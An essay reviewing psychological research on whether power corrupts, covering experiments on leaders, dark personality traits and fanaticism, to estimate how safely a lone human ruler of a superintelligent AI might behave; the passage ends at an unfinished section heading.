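Many Turks feel that their president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, changed from a man of the people into a tyrant. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* considers whether power changed him or whether he was ruthless all along and rose because of it. A third possibility is that he always wanted to silence his critics and only later became able to. These explanations are hard to separate using historical cases because rulers aren't chosen at random.

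Psychologists can assign small amounts of power at random, so they can rule out the explanation that powerful people treat others worse because worse people seek power. It is harder to tell whether power changed someone's character or only let them do what they already wanted. If it changes character, even a kind sole ruler may become cruel. Otherwise, a ruler could stay as kind or as cruel as they were at the start for centuries.

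### Two theories of why power corrupts

In 2003, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the best-known psychological theory of how power affects behavior. In their theory, people tend to pursue rewards but hold back when they notice a threat or worry about what others think. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can punish them, so they pursue rewards more and hold back less. For example, an office clerk who is angry with a colleague may stay polite because he will need her help tomorrow, while his manager, who needs nobody's help, is more likely to shout at her.

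Loosened inhibition isn't always bad, since it can lead people to act when others would hesitate. In the Live Science article *Your Boss Really is Clueless*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky said that power is "like having a gas pedal without a good steering wheel".

Herd blames fear for much of rulers' cruelty, but in Keltner's theory, fear of the consequences is much of what keeps people considerate. Both could be right, because they have different fears in mind. A ruler who fears a plot may kill the suspected plotters, while a manager who fears complaints may control his temper, and secure power would remove both fears.

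Keltner also thinks people usually gain influence by helping others and then lose the habits that earned it. A Deseret News opinion piece about his work (2026) greatly exaggerates when it calls the result "literal brain damage". Keltner has compared powerful people to patients with injuries to the front of the brain, but similar behavior is not evidence of an injury.

Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. A tribal chief who used his position to take more wives and get more meat for his children would have left more descendants. But a man who announced this plan would never have become chief, and people are poor liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured men who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and that they would do better. These men did not plan to betray anyone, but once in charge they found that the privileges felt good and seemed deserved.

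If Yudkowsky is right, a future ruler's sincere promises are weak evidence of what he will do. Feeling secure wouldn't do much to restrain him, since the temptation comes from having power, not from fear of losing it. Yudkowsky says he once felt this temptation while drafting his own account after a reporter wrote a hostile article about him. He realised he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would check, and the thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. He concludes that people can resist the temptation, but thinks those who do should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power rather than trust themselves with it.

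Yudkowsky admits that hunter-gatherer bands are a problem for this theory, because they seldom let one man gain much more power than the rest. According to *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, tribes restrained their leaders with criticism, ridicule, disobedience and desertion, and sometimes killed them. Chiefs may therefore have had too few chances to exploit power for evolution to shape people as the theory claims. If people instead evolved to behave well because they expected such punishments, a ruler with no reason to expect them might behave worse than any chief. We can't work out the strength of the effect from either version, so we need experiments.

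### Famous experiments that are weaker than they look

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. In one experiment, 57 students then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33 per cent of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to see things from another person's point of view.

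A much larger study, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), failed to reproduce the effect. It also tested nine other psychological effects, and involved 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools and another 737 online. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists this as the only attempt and as a failure. A real ruler may well stop seeing things from his subjects' side, but the original experiment gives us little reason to think so.

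Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Galinsky reported in 2010 that power makes people hypocritical. In their first experiment, 61 Dutch students recalled having or lacking power. Some then judged how acceptable it is to exaggerate travel expenses, and those who had recalled power were stricter. Others rolled dice in private and reported the result, with higher numbers earning more lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged about 50, but the students who had recalled power reported about 70 on average, and those who had recalled lacking it reported about 59.

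The experiment was small, and Stapel later admitted inventing data for many other papers. The journal has not retracted this one, but his involvement is a reason to repeat the experiment independently. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a different study by Lammers and Stapel, which distinguished *social* power (control over others) from *personal* power (freedom from others' control). A sole ruler would have both in full. Mayiwar and Lai found weaker effects on stereotyping, which the original researchers attribute to an unreliable measure in *Social and Personal Power*. They argue that the results largely support them.

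Paul Piff and colleagues studied wealth instead of power. In 2012 they reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In one, observers watched 274 vehicles at a crossroads in the San Francisco Bay Area, and drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others. In another, students who had compared themselves with people at the bottom of society took about twice as many sweets from a jar meant for children as those who had compared themselves with people at the top.

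The statistician Gregory Francis pointed out that seven successes in seven studies of that size was suspiciously many, and estimated the chance of that result at about 2 per cent even if the effects were real. Larger surveys have since found that richer people give and volunteer at least as much as poorer people. In a Dutch field experiment, researchers misdelivered envelopes containing visible cash or a money transfer card. Rich households returned them about twice as often as poor ones, probably in part because poor households needed the money more. That supports Herd's view that need, more than character, causes much petty dishonesty.

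#### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly divided 24 young men into guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He long presented it as proof that ordinary people become cruel when given power over others.

The Stanford Prison Experiment is no longer good evidence that holding power changes how people treat others. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed participants. He found that Philip Zimbardo's team had told the guards beforehand what atmosphere it wanted and had supplied some of the harsh rules. In one recording, the student who played the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The cruellest guard later said he had been playing a part.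 The experiment also had no comparison group of guards without such instructions.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a different mock prison with the BBC in 2002 and did not coach the guards. Those guards were uneasy about their power and failed to work together, and the prisoners overthrew them. So being a guard does not automatically make people cruel. The Stanford experiment does suggest that people will mistreat others when someone in authority tells them it serves a good purpose, which is more relevant to a ruler's officials than to the ruler.

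### Leaders who could pay themselves more

In many experiments on power, people remember or imagine having it, but in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real control over other people's money. They recruited 478 Swiss business students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Participants earned points, which they exchanged for cash. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take 50 extra points and cost the follower 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the follower 180 of the 190.

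Other leaders had three followers, who shared the same total loss. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose an option that enriched him at the group's expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The leaders knew that their followers were in the same room, though nobody could identify anyone else. No follower could remove a leader or retaliate, so insecurity does not explain the leaders' selfishness.

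Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their results have other possible explanations. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money, so it may have tempted people who would not cheat for less. The loss was also split among three followers, so each lost only 20 points when the leader took 50, which may have seemed less cruel than taking 60 from one person. Both explanations still imply that people with more power do more harm, even if their character stays the same.

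A second experiment followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. Beforehand, all the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and they all saw that only about 3 per cent had endorsed the selfish option. The leaders started with one follower each, and 72 of them later gained two more and then the fourth option.

Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in the vote, 47 per cent of those with low power never used it during the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then 39 per cent. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. So leaders became more selfish when their power grew, but not from simply remaining in charge, at least over fifteen decisions.

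People who scored higher on honesty in a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Power had a larger effect on people with more testosterone, though this finding needs to be replicated because there were only 72 high-power leaders. The broken promises fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that people are poor judges of how they will use power, although more than half of the low-power leaders also broke their promises.

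The model that Bendahan and colleagues use helps to show what would differ for a sole ruler. Suppose a leader takes *x*, where other people think *n* is the most he may fairly take. Each unit is worth *g* to him, and each unit beyond *n* costs him *c* in guilt or discomfort. For *x* above *n*, his satisfaction from taking *x* is

*gx* - *c*(*x* - *n*).

In Bendahan and colleagues' model, a leader takes more than his fair share if his gain from doing so (*g*) is greater than his guilt (*c*). They assume that power lowers *c*. A small loss of guilt can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. If *g* is 1 and *c* falls from 1.2 to 0.8, a leader who took only his fair share will take as much as he can.

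For a sole ruler, *g* would be close to zero when he took money, because he already has all he could use, so even *c* = 0.01 might be enough to stop him. But *g* would not be close to zero when he took revenge or made people obey, and power might lower his guilt about those things as well. Leaders in the experiment had no options of that kind.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes a similar experiment that separated two parts of power. Leaders with more followers were less principled in their moral reasoning, while leaders with more options had more scope to act selfishly. A sole ruler would have billions of followers and almost unlimited options, but nobody knows whether either effect keeps growing at that scale.

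### People who became kinder

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported in 2001 that power had opposite effects on different people. They compared students who feel responsible for others' needs with students who think more about what they get in return. In one experiment, some students sat in a professor's chair behind the desk and others sat in the visitor's chair. Each then chose tasks from a list, knowing that another person would have to do the rest. In the professor's chair, the students who felt responsible for others took on more of the work, and the students who thought more about what they got in return left more of it for the other person.

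Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar with *moral identity*, which is how important being fair and caring is to a person's self-image. They asked 102 students to write about either an ordinary day or having power. Each student then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Taking more points gave a student a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

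These results suggest that power reveals what people are already like. They also fit Keltner's theory, because someone with fewer inhibitions may act more freely on generous impulses as well as selfish ones. *How leader greed relates to employee unethical behavior* similarly argues that leaders with more power rely more on their own inclinations, so greedy leaders have more freedom to be greedy.

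Both experiments used weak substitutes for power, sitting in a chair and recalling a memory, and Galinsky's similar method failed in the larger test. When Bendahan and colleagues gave people real money and real authority, honesty did not protect them from the effects of power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but Bendahan's result is a reason not to count on good character. If the results of the two experiments hold, they support Herd's case only when the ruler feels responsible for people, and weaken it otherwise.

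### Does insecurity cause the harm?

The most direct test of Herd's explanation is a set of five experiments in *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010), which compared leaders who could lose their position with leaders who could not. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes these experiments and several later ones from the same laboratory.

The researchers told each leader that he or she would direct a group, judge its members and decide each member's reward. Leaders with *stable* power learned that their position was fixed. Leaders with *unstable* power learned that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, all members had equal authority. The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one member was especially good at the task. That person could help the group a great deal but might also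 replace a leader whose power was unstable.

Participants had also filled in a questionnaire about why they wanted high rank. People with strong *dominance motivation* want authority and control, and agree with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going". People with strong *prestige motivation* want respect and admiration. Many people want both, so the researchers estimated the effect of each separately.

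| Decision | What dominance-motivated leaders did when their power was unstable |
|---|---|
| Who does what in a puzzle task | Gave the best member a stopwatch and let weaker members do the puzzle |
| Whom to leave out | Left out the best member and kept an inept one |
| How many clues to share | Kept most of the best clues to themselves |
| Where to work | Stayed in the same room as the best member, though working apart would help the group |
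| Who may send messages | Stopped the best member from communicating with the others |
| Who takes which test | Gave a hard maths task to a student of literature and creative writing |

When leaders had stable power, these patterns disappeared. Even people who strongly wanted to dominate others shared their clues and let the most skilled member do the important work. Leaders strongly motivated by prestige generally put the group first whether or not they could lose their position. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does, which is almost the opposite of Acton's maxim.

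That is good evidence for part of Herd's argument. The experiments assigned stability at random, so the secure leaders were not simply nicer people, and the same pattern appeared in many different decisions. One study also measured the likely cause, which was leaders' worry that the skilled member would outperform them. Dominance-motivated leaders with unstable power placed their chairs about 5 inches from that member, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals, and the more worried they were, the closer they sat.

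But the experiments measured only what a leader might do to protect his position. The researchers designed the stable condition to remove the conflict between the leader's interests and the group's, so a safe leader had no reason to hide clues from his own group and could be expected to share them. They did not test whether a safe leader would humiliate someone who annoyed him or ban a religion he disliked. The leaders in Bendahan's experiment were just as safe, and many harmed their followers because they could profit from it.

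When participants believed they were competing against another group, dominance-motivated leaders stopped holding back their best members and began to see them as allies. A sole ruler has no rival group. That shouldn't matter if he feels secure, but if he doesn't, he would lack one of the things that made insecure leaders behave better.

We can't yet say whether a ruler whose power was secure would take more risks than an insecure one, because two experiments had conflicting results. Maner and colleagues (2007) used a game in which each pump of a balloon earns the player money, but the player loses that money if the balloon bursts. Leaders with strong dominance or prestige motivation took bigger risks when their position was safe than when they could lose it. Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) also used a balloon game, but found that people with unstable power took more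 risks than people with stable power. If security did make a ruler less careful, his mistakes could be enormous, because nobody else could stop them.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013), groups of three played twenty rounds of a game in which each person could keep money or pay into a common fund. The fund grew by half, and the players shared it equally. Each round also carried a risk that the group would fail and everyone would lose their earnings, but contributions reduced this risk. One player held a privileged position worth 80 units a round, while the others got 50. Players who kept more money had a better chance of winning or holding that position.

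Players didn't know the true risk, but they could secretly pay to make it look higher or lower. A privileged player could therefore frighten the others into contributing, which left them less able to compete for his position. Exaggerating the risk worked well enough to be worth the cost.

In the second study, 96 people played both this version and one in which the computer moved the privileged position at random. When players competed for the position, the privileged player spent 2.3 per cent of his money on exaggerating the threat and the others spent 0.5 per cent. When the position moved at random, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. Competition more than tripled the gap, from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, but privileged players spent more on exaggerating the threat even without it.

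The second part of that result seems to count against Herd, but only weakly, because the position that moved at random was not secure. Its holder lost it in about 60 per cent of the rounds in which the group succeeded, and could do nothing to keep it. Barclay and Benard did not test a position that nobody could lose.

A third study let privileged players divide the common fund as they liked. On average they took 57 per cent of it, though they had contributed only 37 per cent. They also contributed more than before, and their groups failed less often. A powerful leader can thus increase the common fund while taking an unfair share of it, much like the stationary bandit.

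Workplace research supports the same conclusion. Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) found in three experiments and a field study, reported in *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust*, that people with unstable power trusted others less because they worried about losing it. Rice Business' *When Power Feels Precarious, Trust Falls Apart* adds that such leaders distrust even loyal and cooperative colleagues. Sanne Feenstra found in her doctoral research, summarised in the University of Groningen's *The fear of losing power deters leaders from delegating*, that these leaders are also less willing to give employees responsibility. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* that leaders who fear losing power may grab its benefits while they still can, especially in competitive workplaces.

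The idea that insecurity makes leaders suspicious and selfish therefore has support from several teams, more than Galinsky's effect has. Maner and Mead's specific finding, that only leaders motivated by dominance respond badly, rests mainly on work from one laboratory. A large independent replication would be valuable, because it takes many participants to measure an effect well when it depends on both personality and circumstances.

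### Safe but not respected

A ruler whom nobody can remove may still feel despised, and some evidence suggests that power without respect is dangerous. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) told students that they would work with a partner on a business exercise, and gave each student a role that others either respected or looked down on. Some students in each group had the power to decide what their partner must do to qualify for a prize draw. They chose from a list that ranged from harmless tasks to saying "I am filthy" five times or barking like a dog. The students who had power but no respect chose the most degrading tasks.

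They had nothing to gain from this, and the partner could not take their role. If the result is reliable, respect matters as well as security, and an obedient AI can't guarantee respect. A ruler who won power by force and has no claim to it might be much like the student with the despised role.

Fast and Serena Chen found in 2009 that powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive than other powerful people, and that making them feel better about themselves reduced the aggression. A sole ruler would take advice every day from an AI far more capable than he is. He might be grateful for the help, or he might feel useless and look for ways to prove he is still in charge.

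### Hubris syndrome

These experiments last an hour or two. David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that years in high office can cause a personality disorder called *hubris syndrome*. They listed fourteen signs, including a belief that one answers only to history or God, contempt for advice, and treating one's own interests as the nation's. By their criteria, a leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three signs, including at least one of the five they consider unique to the syndrome.

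Owen and Davidson examined a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and identified David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush as cases of hubris syndrome. They think the syndrome develops when a leader has had years of great success with few constraints, and that it usually fades after the leader loses power. If they are right, power changes people, and a ruler who never leaves office would never recover.

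The evidence is thin, however. Seven of the fourteen signs also appear in the standard description of narcissistic personality disorder, so some of these leaders may have been narcissistic before they took office. Owen and Davidson made their diagnoses from biographies and public records, and they knew how each leader's career had turned out. That knowledge could have influenced them, because a leader's decision to go to war can look like contempt for advice if the war proved unpopular, or courage if it went well. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher and a critic of Blair. Psychiatrists' official manuals do not include the syndrome.

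Peter Garrard, Owen and others later looked for changes in how three prime ministers spoke in parliament. Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than John Major did, and Blair used some words that suggest certainty more often as his time in office went on. Counting words is more objective than judging a personality from a biography, but three people are far too few to show that power caused the changes. The prime ministers were also getting older and fighting new political battles, which could have changed how they spoke.

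Even if hubris syndrome is real, these leaders did not have secure power. Thatcher and Blair both left office under pressure from their own parties. Their overconfidence could have come from long success or from the strain of fighting off rivals, and a sole ruler would experience only the success. Jones and Olken also found that economic growth did not improve more after the death of a long-serving leader. This gives some reason to doubt that time in power makes most leaders worse, although growth is a poor measure of a leader's personality.

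### From an hour in a laboratory to centuries of rule

Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, reviewed the research and concluded that psychologists do not fully understand how power affects people's decisions and relationships. Even in Bendahan's second experiment, where leaders earned about $59 each on average, they controlled only how much money they and up to three followers took home. The participants knew that the university would stop them if they became violent, and they returned to living among equals the same afternoon, whereas a sole ruler would have no one above him and no ordinary life to return to.

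Having more power need not change a person proportionally more. A new manager may enjoy giving orders for a month and then find it dull, and a ruler might similarly lose interest in his subjects' obedience. Or he might get used to mild forms of control and need harsher ones for the same pleasure. He would also learn from experience that he could punish innocent people without consequences to himself, so he might feel terrible the first time but nothing by the tenth.

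Whether a ruler gets better or worse with time matters much more over centuries than over an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing something terrible and irreversible. If that chance stays the same, he has about a 95 per cent chance of doing so within 300 years. If it halves every twenty years because he is becoming wiser, as Herd expects, the 300-year chance falls to about 25 per cent, and most of that risk comes in the first few decades.

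An hour-long experiment can't measure how holding power changes the way people treat others over the long term. The closest evidence comes from Bendahan's second experiment, where the leaders whose power never grew, with one follower each, behaved about the same from the first decision to the fifteenth.

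## What kind of person would be likely to hold such power?

Herd's claim is about most people, but the sole ruler would not be chosen at random. The ruler might have won a struggle for control of the superintelligence, held the right office when it arrived, or inherited control from someone else. So we need to know how likely dangerous people are to end up in charge, as well as how rare they are.

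Only people who want control will fight for it. In the comments on Herd's joint post with cousin_it, a reader suggested that good people might fail to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd agreed, but replied that they would probably get over their scruples once an AI warned them that holding back could end in disaster. Some of them might, but people without scruples wouldn't need persuading and could act sooner.

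An heir doesn't have to defeat anyone, so he may be more like an ordinary person. Herd calls hereditary monarchs the closest historical analogy to a sole ruler, and he thinks many of them ruled fairly well. He suspects the bad ones often lived among courtiers who cared nothing for commoners. But the first person to control a superintelligence can't inherit that control, and he may never need an heir if he doesn't age.

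### The dark traits

Psychologists call personality traits *dark* if they make people more likely to harm others or ignore their welfare. They usually study four. *Sadism* is enjoyment of other people's suffering. *Psychopathy* combines a lack of empathy and guilt with recklessness and antisocial behaviour. *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a belief that one deserves special treatment. *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate people to achieve one's ambitions.

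A sole ruler would have little use for Machiavellian scheming, because he could just give orders that nobody could resist. A narcissist might keep his subjects comfortable so that they would admire him, but punish anyone who laughed at him. A ruler with no empathy might forget that his subjects existed. As argued earlier, generosity would use so little of a ruler's wealth that a tiny amount of goodwill would be enough, but some people may have none. A sadist would be the most dangerous, because he would have a reason to hurt people even when he gained nothing else from it.

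People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. The psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler therefore measure the *Dark Factor*, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly while believing that one is justified. Their short questionnaire has sixteen statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

All these traits are matters of degree, and there is no natural point at which a person becomes a psychopath. *What is malevolence?* (2024), a review of the research, shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 per cent had narcissistic personality disorder when the diagnosis required five of nine symptoms, at least one of which had to cause problems in their lives. When every symptom that counted had to cause distress or problems, the figure fell to 1.0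 per cent. The stricter rule makes sense for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it is less useful for judging a future ruler, because a narcissist who is happy with himself may be more dangerous than one who seeks help.

Estimates of psychopathy vary for a similar reason. A review of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults, estimated the rate at 4.5 per cent across all the tests used, but only 1.2 per cent with the best-known clinical checklist. Critics say the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behaviour, so it could miss a callous person who has never broken the law.

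### How common are they?

*What is malevolence?* concludes that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2 per cent of people. It also reports answers to the Dark Factor questionnaire from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries.

| Statement, in short | Worrying answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 16.7% |
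| I would take a punch so that someone I disliked got two | Agree | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 11.8% |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | Disagree | 11.4% |

These percentages are much higher than Herd's estimate that fewer than one person in a hundred is plainly sadistic toward most others, but they could both be right. Someone who agrees with the first statement may be thinking of a man who abused her as a child, and may wish everybody else well. Some people also answer surveys carelessly or as a joke, but if they accounted for 4 percentage points of the agreement, nearly 13 per cent of respondents would still mean it.

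A sole ruler would be dangerous even if he wished to hurt only some people. Most people never act on such wishes, because they lack the means or fear the consequences. A sole ruler could act on them with one order, and his rule would then no longer be humane, even if he thought his victims deserved it.

About 3 per cent of people who take the questionnaire on the researchers' public website average 4 or more out of 5, a score that *What is malevolence?* describes as worrying in anyone with much influence over very advanced AI. But these people chose to take a test of how dark their personality is. They may be unusually worried about themselves or unusually proud of being ruthless, so the figure could be too high or too low for the population as a whole.

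Dishonest answers are a bigger problem when the stakes are high. Most tests ask people to describe themselves, and a clever person who wants power can easily tell that he should deny enjoying cruelty. No existing test can reliably detect this kind of lie. We can therefore use these tests to estimate roughly how common dark traits are, but not to check whether a particular candidate is safe.

### How many people could anyone trust?

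In another online discussion, Herd guessed that about 99 per cent of humanity would be acceptable, and perhaps 95 per cent of the people who control projects to build very advanced AI. A reader took him to mean that 99 per cent of people have more empathy than sadism, and that 90 to 99 per cent of those could safely control the world. Multiplying the two gives 89 to 98 per cent of humanity.

The reader found this bewildering. He had seen estimates of roughly 6 per cent for narcissism, 4 per cent for sadism and 1 to 10 per cent for psychopathy. Allowing for overlap, he thought that about one person in ten had at least one of these traits. He also guessed that more than half of all people either already have such traits or would become corrupt with that much power, and that more than half of the rest would ruin the future despite good intentions. By his guesses, fewer than a quarter of people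 would do well.

Herd and the reader disagree partly about what the traits imply. Herd counts most psychopaths as basically good, so a high rate of psychopathy doesn't refute him unless psychopaths would also rule badly. The reader answers that a ruler doesn't have to hate people to do terrible things to them. One who wanted to be a hero might create worlds full of miserable people so he could rescue them and enjoy their gratitude.

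That example is far-fetched, but ordinary vanity could do similar damage on a smaller scale. Herd's percentages seem reasonable as estimates of how many people would keep others fed and housed. They are much harder to believe as estimates of how many would rule well, since a narcissist who feeds everyone may still be unable to tolerate free speech. The reader's estimate depends mostly on his guesses about corruption and incompetence, which the surveys don't measure.

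Herd and the reader agree more closely about who gets power. Herd puts the exceptions at 1 per cent of humanity but 5 per cent of the people running AI projects. The reader also guessed that psychopathy and narcissism were about five times as likely in such people, though he thought they were probably better than average at staying sane.

### Do people with dark traits become leaders?

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. They found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link was weak (Iowa State University, 2018). Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill the top jobs at every company. People with psychopathic tendencies were also slightly less effective as leaders, according to Medical News Today.

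*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that people with more psychopathic traits had held more leadership positions, but their peers did not rate them more highly as informal leaders. Perhaps they are better at getting appointed than at winning over people who know them well. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers wrote that organisations were failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, although women tended to be penalised for similar behaviour.

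Some parts of psychopathy help a person's career more than others. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (2014), Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues surveyed 3,388 people online and found that leaders and managers tended to score higher on psychopathic traits, especially *fearless dominance*, a mixture of boldness and social confidence. A bold person may still be kind. The reckless side of psychopathy is more likely to lead to prison than to power. A future sole ruler with psychopathic traits would probably be patient, able to plan for years while feeling little for anyone.

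Narcissism is more clearly linked to becoming a leader, probably because narcissists seek attention and often make a good first impression. A leader's narcissism is also linked to destructive leadership. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples, with 5,498 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.44 between the two, which is fairly strong for personality research.

Evidence about politicians is more limited. German candidates for state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on the five-point Dark Factor scale. That is a large gap, especially since politicians have more reason than students to hide dark traits. But the candidates answered only six questions, and they differ from students in age and experience. It would be better to compare them with people of the same age in other jobs.

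Nearly all of this research has trouble showing whether people with dark traits are more likely to rise or whether rising strengthens those traits, as some of the experiments on power suggest. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of studies of dark traits at work, found that most relied on people's descriptions of themselves at a single time, and that the results often conflicted. The leaders studied are also mostly managers, and none of them had to compete for control of the world.

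Herd replies that ruthlessness often fails. In the comments on the joint post, he argued that people often gain power because others see them as trustworthy and cooperative, and that they need broad support to get far. He thinks this works especially well inside companies, where colleagues know one another personally. The weak results for psychopathy and the peer ratings support him.

However, people only have to *seem* trustworthy to win support. *What is malevolence?* gives several reasons why dark traits are hard to spot. For example, people with high levels of these traits tend to hide them, and narcissists can be charming. Turbulent times may also favour ambitious, ruthless risk-takers, and a race to build superintelligence could be very turbulent. The need for broad support protects us less if AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials a would-be ruler once had to win over.

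### From a base rate to a ruler

Suppose that 2 per cent of people have a dangerous level of some dark trait, and that each of them is three times as likely as anyone else to become the sole ruler. In a group of 100 people, the two dangerous ones count as six, and the other 98 count as 98. The chance that the ruler is dangerous is therefore 6/(6 + 98), or about 6 per cent. In general, if a share *b* of people are dangerous and they are *k* times as likely to gain control, the chance is

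*kb* / (*kb* + 1 - *b*).

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Share of people who are dangerous | Equally likely to gain control | Three times as likely | Five times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 21% |

Nobody has measured *k* for a sole ruler. A threefold difference could be plausible even though psychopathy is only weakly linked to leadership, because weak links can matter a lot at the extremes. Suppose a dark trait and success at gaining power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.1. The 2 per cent of people who score highest on the trait would make up about 3 per cent of the most powerful 5 per cent of the population. But the single most powerful person out of eight billion would have a nearly 8 per cent chance of being among those highest scorers. This assumes that the same weak link holds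 all the way to the top, which nobody can check.

A ruler with a dangerous trait wouldn't necessarily be cruel. If half of such rulers were cruel and the other half vain or neglectful, the 6 per cent chance of a dangerous ruler would mean a 3 per cent chance of a cruel one. That falls within Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent for a horrific outcome, so his range looks reasonable for harm from dark traits. But people without these traits can also do enormous harm.

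### The sincere fanatic

Some of the worst rulers believed they were saving the world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. A person can have strong moral convictions without being a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

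Althaus and colleagues estimate that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and Stalin's mass killings. They leave out accidental famines because they want to know what people do on purpose. That makes their list especially relevant to a sole ruler, whose AI could prevent accidents but would carry out his intentions. They admit that some of their classifications are debatable, and most atrocities had several causes. They agree with Herd that greed was the main cause of Leopold's crimes in the Congo.

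A fanatic is a serious problem for Herd's argument because he may count as basically good. Suppose a ruler loves 99 per cent of humanity and wants to make them happy, but believes that the other 1 per cent, about 80 million people, are evil and deserve endless pain. He wishes far more people good than ill. He isn't acting out of fear or for money, so abundance would only make it easier for him to punish the people he thinks are evil.

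Such views are not especially rare. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11 to 14 per cent of those analysed in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

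Answering a survey question about an imaginary hell is very different from creating one. The participants were not a representative sample, many gave inconsistent answers, and some may have rushed to collect their payment. Few would probably order the creation of a hell if they had to watch the result, but a sole ruler wouldn't have to watch. Support for creating hell was also somewhat more common among people who scored higher on sadism or fanaticism.

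Fanaticism and dark traits often go together. Fanatical movements give cruel people a justification and devoted followers, and Althaus and colleagues think the leaders of these movements almost always have strong dark traits. Stalin probably did, but he also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had any power. Adding a separate risk from fanatics to the 6 per cent would therefore count some of them twice.

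Fanatics are good at seizing power by force because they are dedicated and have few moral limits. They seem less likely to win a race to build superintelligence, because dogmatism hinders good science and fanatics struggle to form broad alliances. Althaus and colleagues identify only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's output. A fanatic could still take over a project that more open-minded people had built.

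A dangerous ideology may not look fanatical. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed to the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged in the name of freedom. The reader concluded that confident, mainstream people who see themselves as benevolent can be dangerous too. Such a person might seem like an excellent choice for sole ruler until someone opposed his plans.

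### Why a small chance of cruelty matters so much

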